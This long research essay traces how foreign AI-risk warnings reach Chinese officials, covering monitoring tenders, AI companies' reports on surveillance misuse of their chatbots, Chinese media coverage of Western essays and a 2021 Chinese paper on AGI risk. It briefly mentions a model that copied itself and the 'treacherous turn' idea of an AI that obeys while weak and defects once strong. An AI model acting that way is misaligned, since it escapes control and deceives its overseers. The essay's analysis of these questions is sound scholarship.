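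The study covers one prefecture, and the archive leaves out phone calls and conversations. Nobody can prove that the emails are genuine, although their number and complexity make a forgery unlikely. Of 54 other prefectures the researchers sampled, 45 had the same pattern of career incentives between prefecture and province. Zhuang (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, found something similar in the press. Local newspapers gave less coverage to corruption scandals about senior officials from their own province, even though readers were more interested in them, and the gap was wider when the official was well connected.

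### Would officials hide a foreign warning about AI?

Most foreign warnings about AI accuse nobody in J. Prefecture. If staff there had seen the Canadian engineer's post, they would have had no superior to protect, so Pan and Chen's main finding gives no reason to think they would have concealed it.

She would still have had poor odds. By the study's counts, the department sent up only about 43 per cent of complaints even when they accused neither the prefecture nor a county of wrongdoing. Those complaints also concerned the prefecture's own area, which the department has to monitor. A foreign AI story would at best have got a line in the summary of national news, which the staff compiled mainly from traditional media. The provincial office would not have needed to hear about it from J. Prefecture.

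Officials could again have a motive to omit a warning when it names a Chinese company. If foreign researchers reported that a model made in Hangzhou readily explains how to build a weapon, city leaders who had given the company land and publicity would look bad. The staff who summarise online opinion for the province depend on those leaders for promotion. A similar conflict could arise inside a ministry that both promotes AI and reports on its dangers. This is an inference from how officials treated complaints about land and money in 2014, and no comparable archive shows how an office handled a complaint about AI.

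The study also found that complaints in milder language were much more likely to be passed up to higher levels, with a gap of 51 percentage points between the most positive and the most negative. This result could matter more for general warnings. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a measured paper on how to test models would be more likely to reach senior officials than an open letter about extinction. However, the researchers scored the language with a model trained on Chinese film reviews, which may not accurately measure the tone of a petition, let alone a paper on AI.

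Level-by-level reporting also matters less for foreign material than for local grievances. The Foreign Ministry directly buys information on what Americans are saying, so it does not need prefectures to report it.

### What buyers wanted from foreign platforms

The tenders say in some detail what officials hoped to learn abroad. These are some of the purchases that the Post describes:

| Buyer | Price | What the buyer wanted |
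|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | $531,000 for three years | Monitoring of foreign media and journalists who cover China, from Global Times Online |
| China Daily, a state newspaper | $300,000 | Analysis of Western journalists and of figures in politics, business and media on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube |
| Fuzhou propaganda department | $236,000 | Monitoring of Twitter and Facebook alongside Chinese social media |
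| Shangnan county police | $43,000 | Foreign "sensitive information", with Uyghur and Tibetan translators |
| Beijing police intelligence unit | $30,570 | Profiles of "key personnel", weekly reports on Hong Kong, Taiwan and US relations, and special reports on the US election, from People's Daily Online |

China Daily wanted software that would map the relationships between its targets, find "factions" among them, measure their "China tendencies" and automatically flag "false statements and reports on China". Another state media program, which cost $320,000, built a database of foreign journalists and academics. One analyst, whose unit reports to the Central Propaganda Department, once compiled a report on how negative content about China's leaders spread on Twitter. The report profiled individual academics, politicians and journalists.

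None of these purchases mentions AI or technical commentary of any kind. A foreign computer scientist could well appear in a database of academics, but as someone with opinions about China. The buyers' focus on China would also distort what they learned from AI safety research. If the model that copied itself came from a Chinese company, and the engineer said so, an alarm for negative statements about China might well catch her post, though it would not have caught it if she had tested an American model. The analyst would then have good reason to report the post as a foreign attack on a Chinese product, which would call for a rebuttal.

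Researchers who study procurement records also tend to find what they search for. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a newer study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, which drew on more than 300,000 government and company records. The study is about surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and its author found the records by searching for terms common in China's security system. Searching similar records for "loss of control" or "AI safety" would be a better test of whether any office pays to follow foreign warnings about AI.

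### What AI companies have found

Since 2025, American AI companies have provided further evidence, because some people who build or use monitoring tools in China have asked American chatbots for help. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of users, probably from China, who used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a product they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, it would read posts and comments on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and look for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China.

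According to the pitches, the results also went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in countries including the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of this, and people selling software have reason to exaggerate how important their readers are. The code, which one account used ChatGPT to debug, was somewhat better evidence that a tool existed. Most of it called a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, to do the analysis. OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the tool.

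The same group looked up American think tanks and translated screenshots of English documents. OpenAI does not name the think tanks, and the documents it describes were about Uyghur protests and diplomacy in the Indo-Pacific. Some American think tanks publish on AI, so the operators may have come across that work, but nothing suggests they were looking for it.

Later cases are similar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted help planning a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan six foreign platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. According to Taiwan News, OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 that a person allegedly associated with Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a covert influence campaign with at least hundreds of staff. The campaign's targets included Chinese dissidents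 abroad and Japan's prime minister.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives the most detailed account of routine office work. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) summarises the Chinese cases. The operators in these cases had Claude write dossiers, "clue reports" and daily "situational awareness" reports on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations, Falun Gong and the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, among others. They followed these targets on Chinese platforms and on X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads and LinkedIn.

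Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) adds that Chinese officials used the model to judge how politically sensitive posts were and to pick people for what they called "control". It also reports that religious affairs intelligence work that once took "many teams of analysts" was being done by a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month. If that figure is right, AI can now do much of the noticing, translating and summarising those teams did, and an office could follow foreign AI research with few staff. But senior officials have no more time to read than before, so producing more summaries might make each one less likely to be read.

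AI or technical commentary was not a target in any of these cases. This is only limited evidence that officials do not monitor such commentary, because the companies were looking for abuse, and a threat report would not mention an official who simply asked a chatbot to summarise a foreign paper on AI risk. The closest example is a user who asked ChatGPT for daily breaking news relevant to China, including news on the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. OpenAI included that request in its October 2025 report because the user appeared to have government links and the topics were political.

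In two cases from June 2026, AI appears only as a topic to post about. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary matched that of China's public security system. They produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of seeking dominance in AI and other technologies. They also asked for ideas for a system to scrape "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk alerts, but their requests for public-opinion risk assessments were about protests, school bullying and traffic enforcement. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a separate group that posed as Americans and criticised US data centres. Its members must have known a little about the American debate over AI to use it for propaganda, but OpenAI does not report that they told anyone in Beijing about the critics' concerns.

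### The collection of foreign science

China's system for collecting foreign science is much older than the internet. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), which now belongs to the science ministry, MOST, has long been the main centre for acquiring, processing and distributing foreign technical material. In 1958 China opened a university to train people for this work, with departments of technical information, translation and library science. A national meeting that year drew up a plan for a network of information offices, along with training requirements and secrecy rules. The staff's job was to translate foreign research for people who could use it, at a time when few Chinese engineers could get foreign journals.

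Someone at a Chinese university can now read a new AI paper within hours after it is posted. Official monitoring therefore affects whether officials hear about the paper more than whether anyone in China sees it.

*China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) describes how MOST also has science and technology diplomats in Chinese embassies and consulates across 52 countries. They work for the ministry's international cooperation department, following breakthroughs in their host country and looking for investment opportunities for Chinese companies. In principle, their reports have a short route to the party's science commission, because MOST houses the commission's office. Unlike a yuqing analyst in Fuzhou, a science diplomat may also know enough to tell a serious result from a rumour.

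These diplomats have a reason to report what China could buy, copy or invest in. American researchers who study the system also focus on what China gains from foreign work. For example, the cover of Hannas and Chang's *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), a study for CSET, carries the Chinese words for "technology transfer". Researchers with this focus have had less reason to ask whether the same channels also carry warnings.

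A paper that warns of a danger may also report a new capability. Suppose a laboratory in London reports that its new model can break into company networks without help, and argues that nobody should release such a model without further tests. A science diplomat could reasonably report this as a breakthrough. A reader at MOST would learn that Britain had a model with valuable skills, and might conclude that China needed one too. The person who wrote the summary would determine whether it included the laboratory's argument about testing. A purely theoretical paper on loss of control describes no product to acquire and would be easier to leave out.

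CSET's *Fueling China's Innovation* lists advice on science policy among the main functions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's largest research organisation, alongside research and commercialisation. The academy is also linked to opinion monitoring through GoLaxy, a company that grew out of its Institute of Computing Technology. GoLaxy built a system to scan foreign political discussion and run fake accounts, according to leaked documents described in *Beijing's Bot Army Has Names, Addresses, and a Customer List*, a newsletter article hostile to Beijing that summarises other people's research. In one project, GoLaxy sorted 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and flagged about 3,000 as key figures. The academy's scientists could explain a foreign AI paper to officials. Some of its engineers have former colleagues who sell software for watching foreigners, but there is no sign that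 the software was ever set to look for AI papers.

A large collection also doesn't show that many people read it. Some of the papers ISTIC holds may never be opened, and Foreign Ministry officials may only skim the briefings the ministry buys under a three-year contract. The Post's reporters could not see the data that the systems had gathered, and tenders show only what buyers hoped to receive. The best evidence here that anyone read the results is the analyst's report on how criticism of China's leaders spread on Twitter, because someone had to request it. A similar request about AI, such as a ministry's order for a monthly digest of foreign safety research, would show that officials wanted the warnings as well as the technology.

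## Which Chinese institutions read and cite foreign writing on AI risk

Published Chinese texts are easier to check than tenders or leaked emails because they have dates and sometimes footnotes. Journalists, scholars and staff at ministry think tanks have taken up foreign warnings about AI, in one case within about an hour. It is much harder to show that a particular official read any of these texts.

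### Technology media

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. About an hour later, *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) appeared on Sina Finance with a Chinese translation of Amodei's post announcing the essay. The translation included his promise to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's systems that its employees have.

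Longer commentary appeared a few days later. On 16 September, DoNews published She Zongming's column *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, which compares advanced AI to a martial arts manual in a Jin Yong novel that every fighter wants and that can drive a student mad. She Zongming considers Amodei's worry reasonable and traces it to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about self-improving machines in 1965. But the column contrasts Amodei, whose company sells AI, with Wang Chongyang, the character who locks the manual away and does not sell copies.

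*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) has the best count of Chinese coverage of foreign writing on AI risk. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Likely total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
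| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and others) | A US–China race could lead to superintelligence within a few years | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Amodei) | Powerful AI brings several grave risks, which people can defend against | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

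Chinese writers were sometimes interested in an essay for reasons other than its warning. They returned to "Situational Awareness" about a year after it appeared because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well.

The Chinese sources also tended to cut the parts about China. Only 43 per cent mentioned US–China competition, although it is central to all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of "The Adolescence of Technology" but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Duff thinks writers and editors mostly made these choices themselves, since the originals are freely accessible in China. The cuts may even help a warning about loss of control spread, because an analyst could forward the edited text to a superior without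 forwarding an attack on the party.

Duff calls the coverage serious and sympathetic, but his figures support "sympathetic" less well, since 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essays. Threads on AI 2027 drew nearly 200,000 views on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Many contributors objected to how AI 2027 portrays China, and some dismissed it as half science fiction.

The number of articles also overstates how many people read the originals. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, covered AI 2027 within a day of its release and said the 71-page report had 76 pages. Other Chinese accounts repeated the mistake, so some of their writers probably copied from one another.

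All four essays had prominent authors or a lot of publicity. The Canadian engineer's forum post about her self-copying model had neither, so Duff's counts don't show how posts like hers fare. Much of the technical debate on AI risk happens on two such forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and their ideas can reach China without a translation. One Zhihu contributor took AI 2027 more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had come true, the best known of which was a 2021 LessWrong post. Younger Chinese researchers also follow foreign arguments on X, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article that draws mostly on Chinese-language sources.

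Duff suggests that outlets such as AI Era may influence policymakers, which is plausible because officials presumably use WeChat too. But he does not identify an official who read any of the 61 sources, and nobody has shown that any Chinese official reads LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

### State media

State media covered deepfakes early but have paid much less attention to essays about superintelligence. In Duff's sample, The Paper, a state-owned news site, carried pieces on AI 2027 and "The Adolescence of Technology", and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". He found no other state-affiliated coverage. For AI 2027, The Paper reprinted AI Era's article, whose timeline left out everything about China.

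State media may find it easier to publish a warning when a Chinese expert gives it. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) consists of excerpts from an interview with Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about the risks of AI agents. The editors introduce it by noting "growing concerns" about agents but don't say whose, so readers can't tell from the introduction whether the concerns began in China or abroad.

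Global Times commented on Amodei's September essay the day after it appeared. *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, summarises the commentary. Global Times granted that AI's rapid progress had created safety risks and a danger of losing control that threatened all of humanity, but it called the essay a "Cold War script". Amodei wanted to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop its companies from training models on the output of American ones, and guard American models against theft. Once China was further behind, the democracies would seek a joint slowdown.

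Tech writers had kept the warning in Amodei's January essay and dropped the hostility to China. Global Times did nearly the reverse in September. An official who learned about Amodei from AI Era would remember a worried scientist, while one who read Global Times would remember an American trying to hold China back. Both descriptions have some basis in what he wrote.

When a Reuters reporter asked about the American calls to slow down AI, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that spreading "threat narratives" would disrupt global AI governance, according to UDN's *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本*. He could have learned of the calls from the question itself and given this answer without anyone at the ministry having read the essay.

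### University institutes

Fudan University in Shanghai has an institute that comments on foreign AI policy within days or weeks. On 15 June it published *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), four days after the Amodei essay it discusses. On 17 June it published *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), about an Anthropic report of 4 June. This second commentary summarises Anthropic's warning in the report that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. It then notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, days before calling for a pause.

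Fudan published both commentaries in English for foreign readers, but they are still good evidence that scholars at a leading university follow Anthropic's publications closely. Like She Zongming and Global Times, the Fudan commentators asked what the warning's author stood to gain. Chinese readers can accept that a danger is real and still distrust the foreigner who proposes a remedy, especially if the remedy would leave his company or country ahead.

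### Ministry think tanks

Staff at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, sometimes help to draft regulations, so what they read matters more. CAICT's 2018 white paper on AI security lists four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, data security, algorithmic security and information security, in DigiChina's translation. An AI system that escapes its operators' control does not fit easily into any of them. By July 2021 CAICT had taken some interest in the longer term. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which CAICT wrote with JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the e-commerce company JD.com, recommends caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. It also recommends commercial insurance for AI, so catastrophe was not its main focus.

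In April 2025 Alibaba and a standards institute under the industry ministry published a report on how Alibaba makes its models safe. The report referred extensively to foreign practice, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. Alibaba used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, and claimed to have improved on a filter from Meta. But the report mostly concerned compliance with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks, though fear of such risks lay behind some of the foreign techniques.

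In March 2025, researchers at CASTED, a think tank under the science ministry (MOST), warned that people could use AI to design toxins and bioweapons, or to work out how to spread a pathogen. They recommended registering the institutions and staff that work on dual-use technologies. They also pointed to foreign spending on biosecurity as a reason for China to spend more, an argument similar to the one scientists made in 1984 for an Antarctic station. One of the researchers, Xu Ye, had helped to draft several Five-Year Plans and the 2017 national AI plan. Xu is therefore a much more promising reader of foreign warnings than a tech blogger, though people who help to draft a plan don't necessarily decide what goes into it.

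### Security think tanks and party journals

Chinese scholars of international security cite foreign work on military AI, though not always for its warnings. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a report by Zhu Rongsheng (2021) for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, cites a study that Frank Slijper, Alice Beck and Daan Kayser wrote for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons. Zhu used it to support the statement that six countries' armed forces were investing more in AI. The footnote shows that Zhu knew the study, but a general who read the sentence would learn which countries were investing but not why PAX objected.

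Party journals are closer to officials. In February 2025, People's Tribune, a journal that People's Daily manages, published an essay by Lu Chuanying of Tongji University. AI Safety in China reports that Lu wanted China to put existential risk from AI (the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future) on its national security agenda. He also warned about automated cyberattacks and the use of opaque AI systems in nuclear command. He proposed a Chinese body to coordinate safety work between government, industry and researchers, and mentioned the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model.

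The newsletter notes that Lu's three types of risk resemble those in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The full report came out only a week before Lu's essay, so if he did borrow the categories, he more likely took them from the interim version of May 2024. He had also taken part in talks with American think tanks on AI and cybersecurity, and could have heard the categories there.

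Two months later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on national security in Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal. Chen wrote that AI could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power, and that it must be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". The newsletter AI Safety in China interprets this phrase as a sign of concern about loss of control. That is possible, but Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, thinks leaders had long used the phrase mainly to mean national security and China's sovereign control over AI. Chen also complained that advanced countries were maliciously trying to block latecomers. Nothing in the newsletter's account points to a foreign paper or essay behind his remarks. Lu's essay names the danger and has a recognisable foreign parallel, but no official is known to have read it.

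### The 2021 paper on strong AI

A paper from June 2021 has a much clearer link to foreign writing. Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and five colleagues published it in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, under a title that Logogram translates as "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". "Security" here again translates *anquan*. The academy funded the work through a consulting project on AI, so the paper was connected to policy advice from the start. Huang led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. Gao sat on high-level advisory bodies and had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018.

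Nine of the paper's 23 references are foreign works. They include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Amodei, was then little known; *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark; Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*; and *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Huang, Gao and colleagues cite Bostrom's book at least five times, using the Oxford edition although a Chinese translation had come out in 2015.

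The paper identifies three sources of danger. People cannot fully explain how a model reaches its results, so they cannot be sure of its objective. Algorithms and hardware fail, as when a wrong assumption in trading software caused a stock market crash. And a system that can redesign itself may improve so fast that people can no longer understand or control it. The paper concludes that the default result of such an "intelligence explosion" would "inevitably be catastrophic".

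Much of this follows Bostrom closely, including in places where the paper does not cite him.

| In the 2021 paper | In *Superintelligence* | Cited at that point? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI may obey people while it is weak and stop when it is strong enough (the "treacherous turn") | The same idea and name | Yes |
| Four ways to select an AI's motives: direct specification, domesticity, augmentation and indirect normativity | The same four | Yes |
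| An AI with the goal of making people smile might stimulate their muscles | Nearly the same example | No |
| Good behaviour in early tests is no proof of later reliability, so controlling an AI is an unusual principal–agent problem | The same argument | No |
| Humanity should design a "controlled intelligence explosion" with the right starting conditions | A "controlled detonation" with chosen initial conditions | No |

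The comparison also helps explain why the paper is hard to follow. Logogram criticises a passage in which Huang, Gao and colleagues call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give an AI human values, then abruptly say that only simulating the whole human brain could reproduce how people acquire them. Bostrom goes through several possible methods in turn and explains what is wrong with each. The paper shortens this survey so much that it reads like a series of contradictory recommendations. An editor who shortened the paper further for a busy official would probably lose even more of the reasoning.

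The proposals mix Bostrom's ideas with more ordinary engineering. Huang, Gao and colleagues called for research into how models work, fixed rules that limit what a system can do, and monitoring that can interrupt it. They also recommended technical standards for models, training methods, data and safety, as well as international cooperation and more training for specialists. A Chinese standards committee could act on several of these without believing in an intelligence explosion. They wrote that China lagged behind the international frontier in AGI safety research, and urged closer attention to foreign discussions of AGI policy.

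### From a footnote to an official

The 2021 paper proves the first two of the five steps: influential Chinese scientists had noticed *Superintelligence*, and they had put its main arguments into Chinese in a journal that policy advisers could easily find. It does not prove that anyone selected it for circulation or that a minister read it.

Sheehan considers the paper notable largely because of Gao's standing, but writes that its effect on government deliberations was at first unclear. The earliest hint of an effect came in September 2021, when the science ministry committee called for human control of AI. An idea could plausibly pass from one group of advisers to another in three months, but this call is so general that the committee could have taken it from dozens of foreign documents or thought of it independently.

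Gao's access to leaders is the closest link in this evidence to a person with authority, but it doesn't show what he told them. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility, so he may not have told anyone that its dangers were urgent.

Footnotes can also show foreign material passing from officials to scientists, which a search only for scholars informing officials would miss. Huang, Gao and colleagues cited a notice on the science ministry's website as their source for a European declaration on AI. They also cited a report on AI governance around the world by CAICT, a government think tank. In both cases, government staff had collected the foreign material before the scientists used it.

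### Other scientists' views

Logogram warns that Chinese experts rarely contradict party policy in public and that some may talk about AI safety to look farsighted. But most of the statements it collects are in Chinese and come from events for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant for foreigners.

Huang's later remarks show that a foreign proposal can win a Chinese supporter without changing much. He signed the American Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. In 2025 he claimed, implausibly, that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. In the same interview he said the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, and that nobody should blunt the spear. His laboratory has produced little safety research.

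Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institution, which has produced some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. He spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Shortly before he presented it, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, published a similar graph with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other. Logogram suggests that METR may have influenced him. The timing is consistent with that, but he could easily have come up with the idea independently. Zhou's plan for safer AGI openly draws on the American computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation.

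Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, worries for different reasons. He thinks that systems trained on data are unreliable and hard to explain or control, and that a "third generation" of AI must combine them with older, knowledge-based methods. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when they became about as intelligent as humans, but had "already lost control" of rudimentary ones. He then considered deepfake fraud a serious danger but dismissed the danger of using AI to make weapons. He has since warned of catastrophe if machines develop a consciousness of their own. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells products for securing AI systems, so he has some commercial interest in the subject.

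### Did Chinese experts reach these concerns independently?

Some Chinese researchers probably came to worry about AI risk independently of foreign writing, at least in part. People who build neural networks can see for themselves that the systems are hard to explain and sometimes fail in unexpected ways. Zhang's complaint about loss of control seems to draw more on his own field than on Bostrom. As Logogram points out, Chinese researchers have read science fiction too, and people nearly everywhere are uneasy about changes they can't control.

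Chinese scholars have also developed their own vocabulary for technological catastrophe. In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机*, Liu Yidong (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that advanced technology was becoming less controllable and that all of humanity's defences against it had serious gaps. He wrote about "ruin-causing knowledge" (*zhihui zhishi*) and a need for "hard ethics". He said trade wars and arms races made matters worse, and wanted new ways of making decisions about technology. He was writing about technology in general, and could have reached his conclusions without reading any foreign work on AI.

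The argument that Chinese writers reached these ideas independently is much weaker when the match with foreign writing is specific. Two people could separately decide that machines should remain under human control, but they are very unlikely to come up with the same four methods of choosing an AI's motives and give them the same names. Chinese scientists also had plenty of contact with foreign thought before they wrote about risk. Zhang spent two years at an American university around the end of the 1970s, and Zhou worked at IBM for years before he took up AI safety in public.

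Huang's writing suggests how the two origins can combine. In January 2015 he published an article on whether imitating the human brain, the subject of his own research, could produce a "superbrain". Bostrom's book had appeared in English six months earlier, and the article ends with a line adapted from Alan Turing, so Huang was not writing in isolation, but the tone was his own. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humans and help them go beyond their physical limits, though he admitted that it might turn out to be a devil rather than an angel. By 2021 he and six co-authors had written a paper that called catastrophe the default result, in terms close to Bostrom's. Reading *Superintelligence* may have changed his view of a subject he already cared about, but his co-authors' influence or six years of rapid progress in AI could also explain the difference.

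## How foreign ideas entered China's first AI regulations

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) starts with two rules that the CAC had already issued, on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes, and works back to the people and texts behind them. American work appears in the history of both rules, but Chinese scandals did more to prompt them.

### Working back from a finished rule

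Sheehan calls this method reverse engineering. He breaks a regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then looks for the source of each. Distinctive terms are the easiest to trace. "Algorithmic recommendation", for example, is unusual enough in Chinese that he could find when state newspapers began using it and which company they were attacking at the time. He also spoke to advisers who had helped draft the rules, which matters because most of the drafting happened in private.

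He arranges what he finds in a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- Events: a new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem, and economic conditions limit what regulators can do about it.
- Ideology: Xi's priorities and the party's view of the world determine which events count as problems.
- The world of ideas: scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue about what to do.
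- The bureaucracies: ministries and party bodies draft the rule, bargain over it and sign it.

Foreign debates about AI belong to the third layer, so in this model a foreign idea usually helps to explain or solve a problem that officials have already recognised. The order is loose, since a proposal can go back and forth between the layers several times before it becomes a rule.

Tracing clauses back to their sources can identify only ideas that made it into the regulations. It misses any foreign warning that the CAC read but decided not to act on.

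### Deepfakes, from Reddit to the civil code

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone on the American discussion site Reddit who, in late 2017, used AI to put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic films. The outcry alerted American policy specialists to the threat such videos posed to privacy and to the risk of mass disinformation. In August 2018, Science and Technology Daily published the first article in Chinese state media to mention deepfakes. It reported on a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to identify fake videos.

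Most Chinese people heard about the technology six months later. In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" uploaded a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi. The clip spread at once, and people argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. He removed it and apologised within two days.

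State media coverage then grew, and Sheehan found that almost every early article on deepfakes cited research from the United States. He names these sources:

- the DARPA project, in Science and Technology Daily
- "How Should Countries Tackle Deepfakes?", a video from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which Beijing Youth Daily cited in an article on the Face Change Bro affair
- technical research from New York University
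- reports by other American think tanks
- a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed made with the actor and director Jordan Peele

The DARPA project was about spotting fakes, and the Carnegie video was about what governments could do, so Chinese readers got some possible responses along with the warning.

Sheehan doesn't say how many articles he read, so "almost every" is hard to check. He also works for Carnegie and argues that Americans can influence Chinese rules, so he has some interest in the finding. His examples are specific, though, and anyone can look them up. They show that Chinese journalists turned to American experts to explain a Chinese scandal, but they don't show whether regulators did the same.

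Lawmakers moved quickly. In April 2019 a subcommittee of the national legislature announced changes to the draft civil code that would ban the use of "information technology fabrication" to violate a person's rights over their own likeness. It said that "some ministries", which it did not name, had raised the issue of deepfakes and asked for the code to deal with problems such as face-swapping. Those ministries could have learned about the technology from the American research, the television clip or both.

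### The technical committee

The CAC also wanted to understand the technology. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) to form a Cyberspace Technical Committee on AI's role in online content. Several ministries had prompted the alliance's creation in 2017 to connect companies, universities and government. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs the alliance in practice, and it led the new committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

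In its first year the committee worked on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the use of AI to detect illegal content. It held seminars and workshops with academics, think tanks and the big platform companies. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting deepfakes, and to send recommendations. It also drafted methods for evaluating detection software and built a prototype system for managing fabricated videos. Sheehan knows this mainly from a slide deck the alliance posted on its website in 2020.

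A committee like this is a likely place for foreign research to reach a regulator. The CAC had little technical expertise of its own, and the engineers on the committee would have read American papers on detection as part of their work. But Sheehan's account does not mention the committee discussing any foreign paper.

It is also unclear whether the committee's date, "early 2019," falls just before or just after the face-swap video. If the CAC acted before the video, it was already worried about AI and online content without a Chinese deepfake scandal to prompt it, and American coverage may have contributed to that worry.

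Another scandal followed in August 2019, when a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Journalists asked the CAC's deputy director about regulating it. In November the CAC and two other bodies issued a rule on online audio and video that banned using deep learning to create fake news and required conspicuous labels on false recordings. Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a hasty response to Zao.

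Labelling became one of the main requirements of the later deepfake rule, but he doesn't trace it to any foreign source. There is therefore much more evidence that foreigners influenced how Chinese writers understood the danger than that they supplied the remedy.

### How "deepfake" became "deep synthesis"

The Central Committee document of December 2020 that called for action on recommendation algorithms also listed deepfakes. By then Tencent, the company behind WeChat, was already trying to change how the technology was discussed. Its film, streaming and games businesses could make heavy use of AI-generated content, so a harsh rule would have been expensive for the company.

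Tencent's in-house policy institute published a report on AI-generated content in May 2020. The report called the use of "deepfake" for all such content "amateur and unscientific" and proposed "deep synthesis" (*shendu hecheng*) instead. It acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and described American and European proposals for laws against deepfakes at some length, but warned governments not to rush. Chinese readers thus learned about foreign legislation partly from Tencent, which hoped to limit legislation in China.

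The new term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of its draft rule. Three bodies signed the final version on 25 November 2022, and it took effect in January 2023. Nobody outside the process knows whether Tencent lobbied for the term directly or drafters picked it up on their own.

The change partly worked against Tencent. The company had defined the technology broadly to show how many harmless uses it had, and the CAC adopted that definition along with Tencent's vocabulary. A rule that began with face-swapped videos ended up covering AI-generated text and image enhancement. Sheehan acknowledges that regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway.

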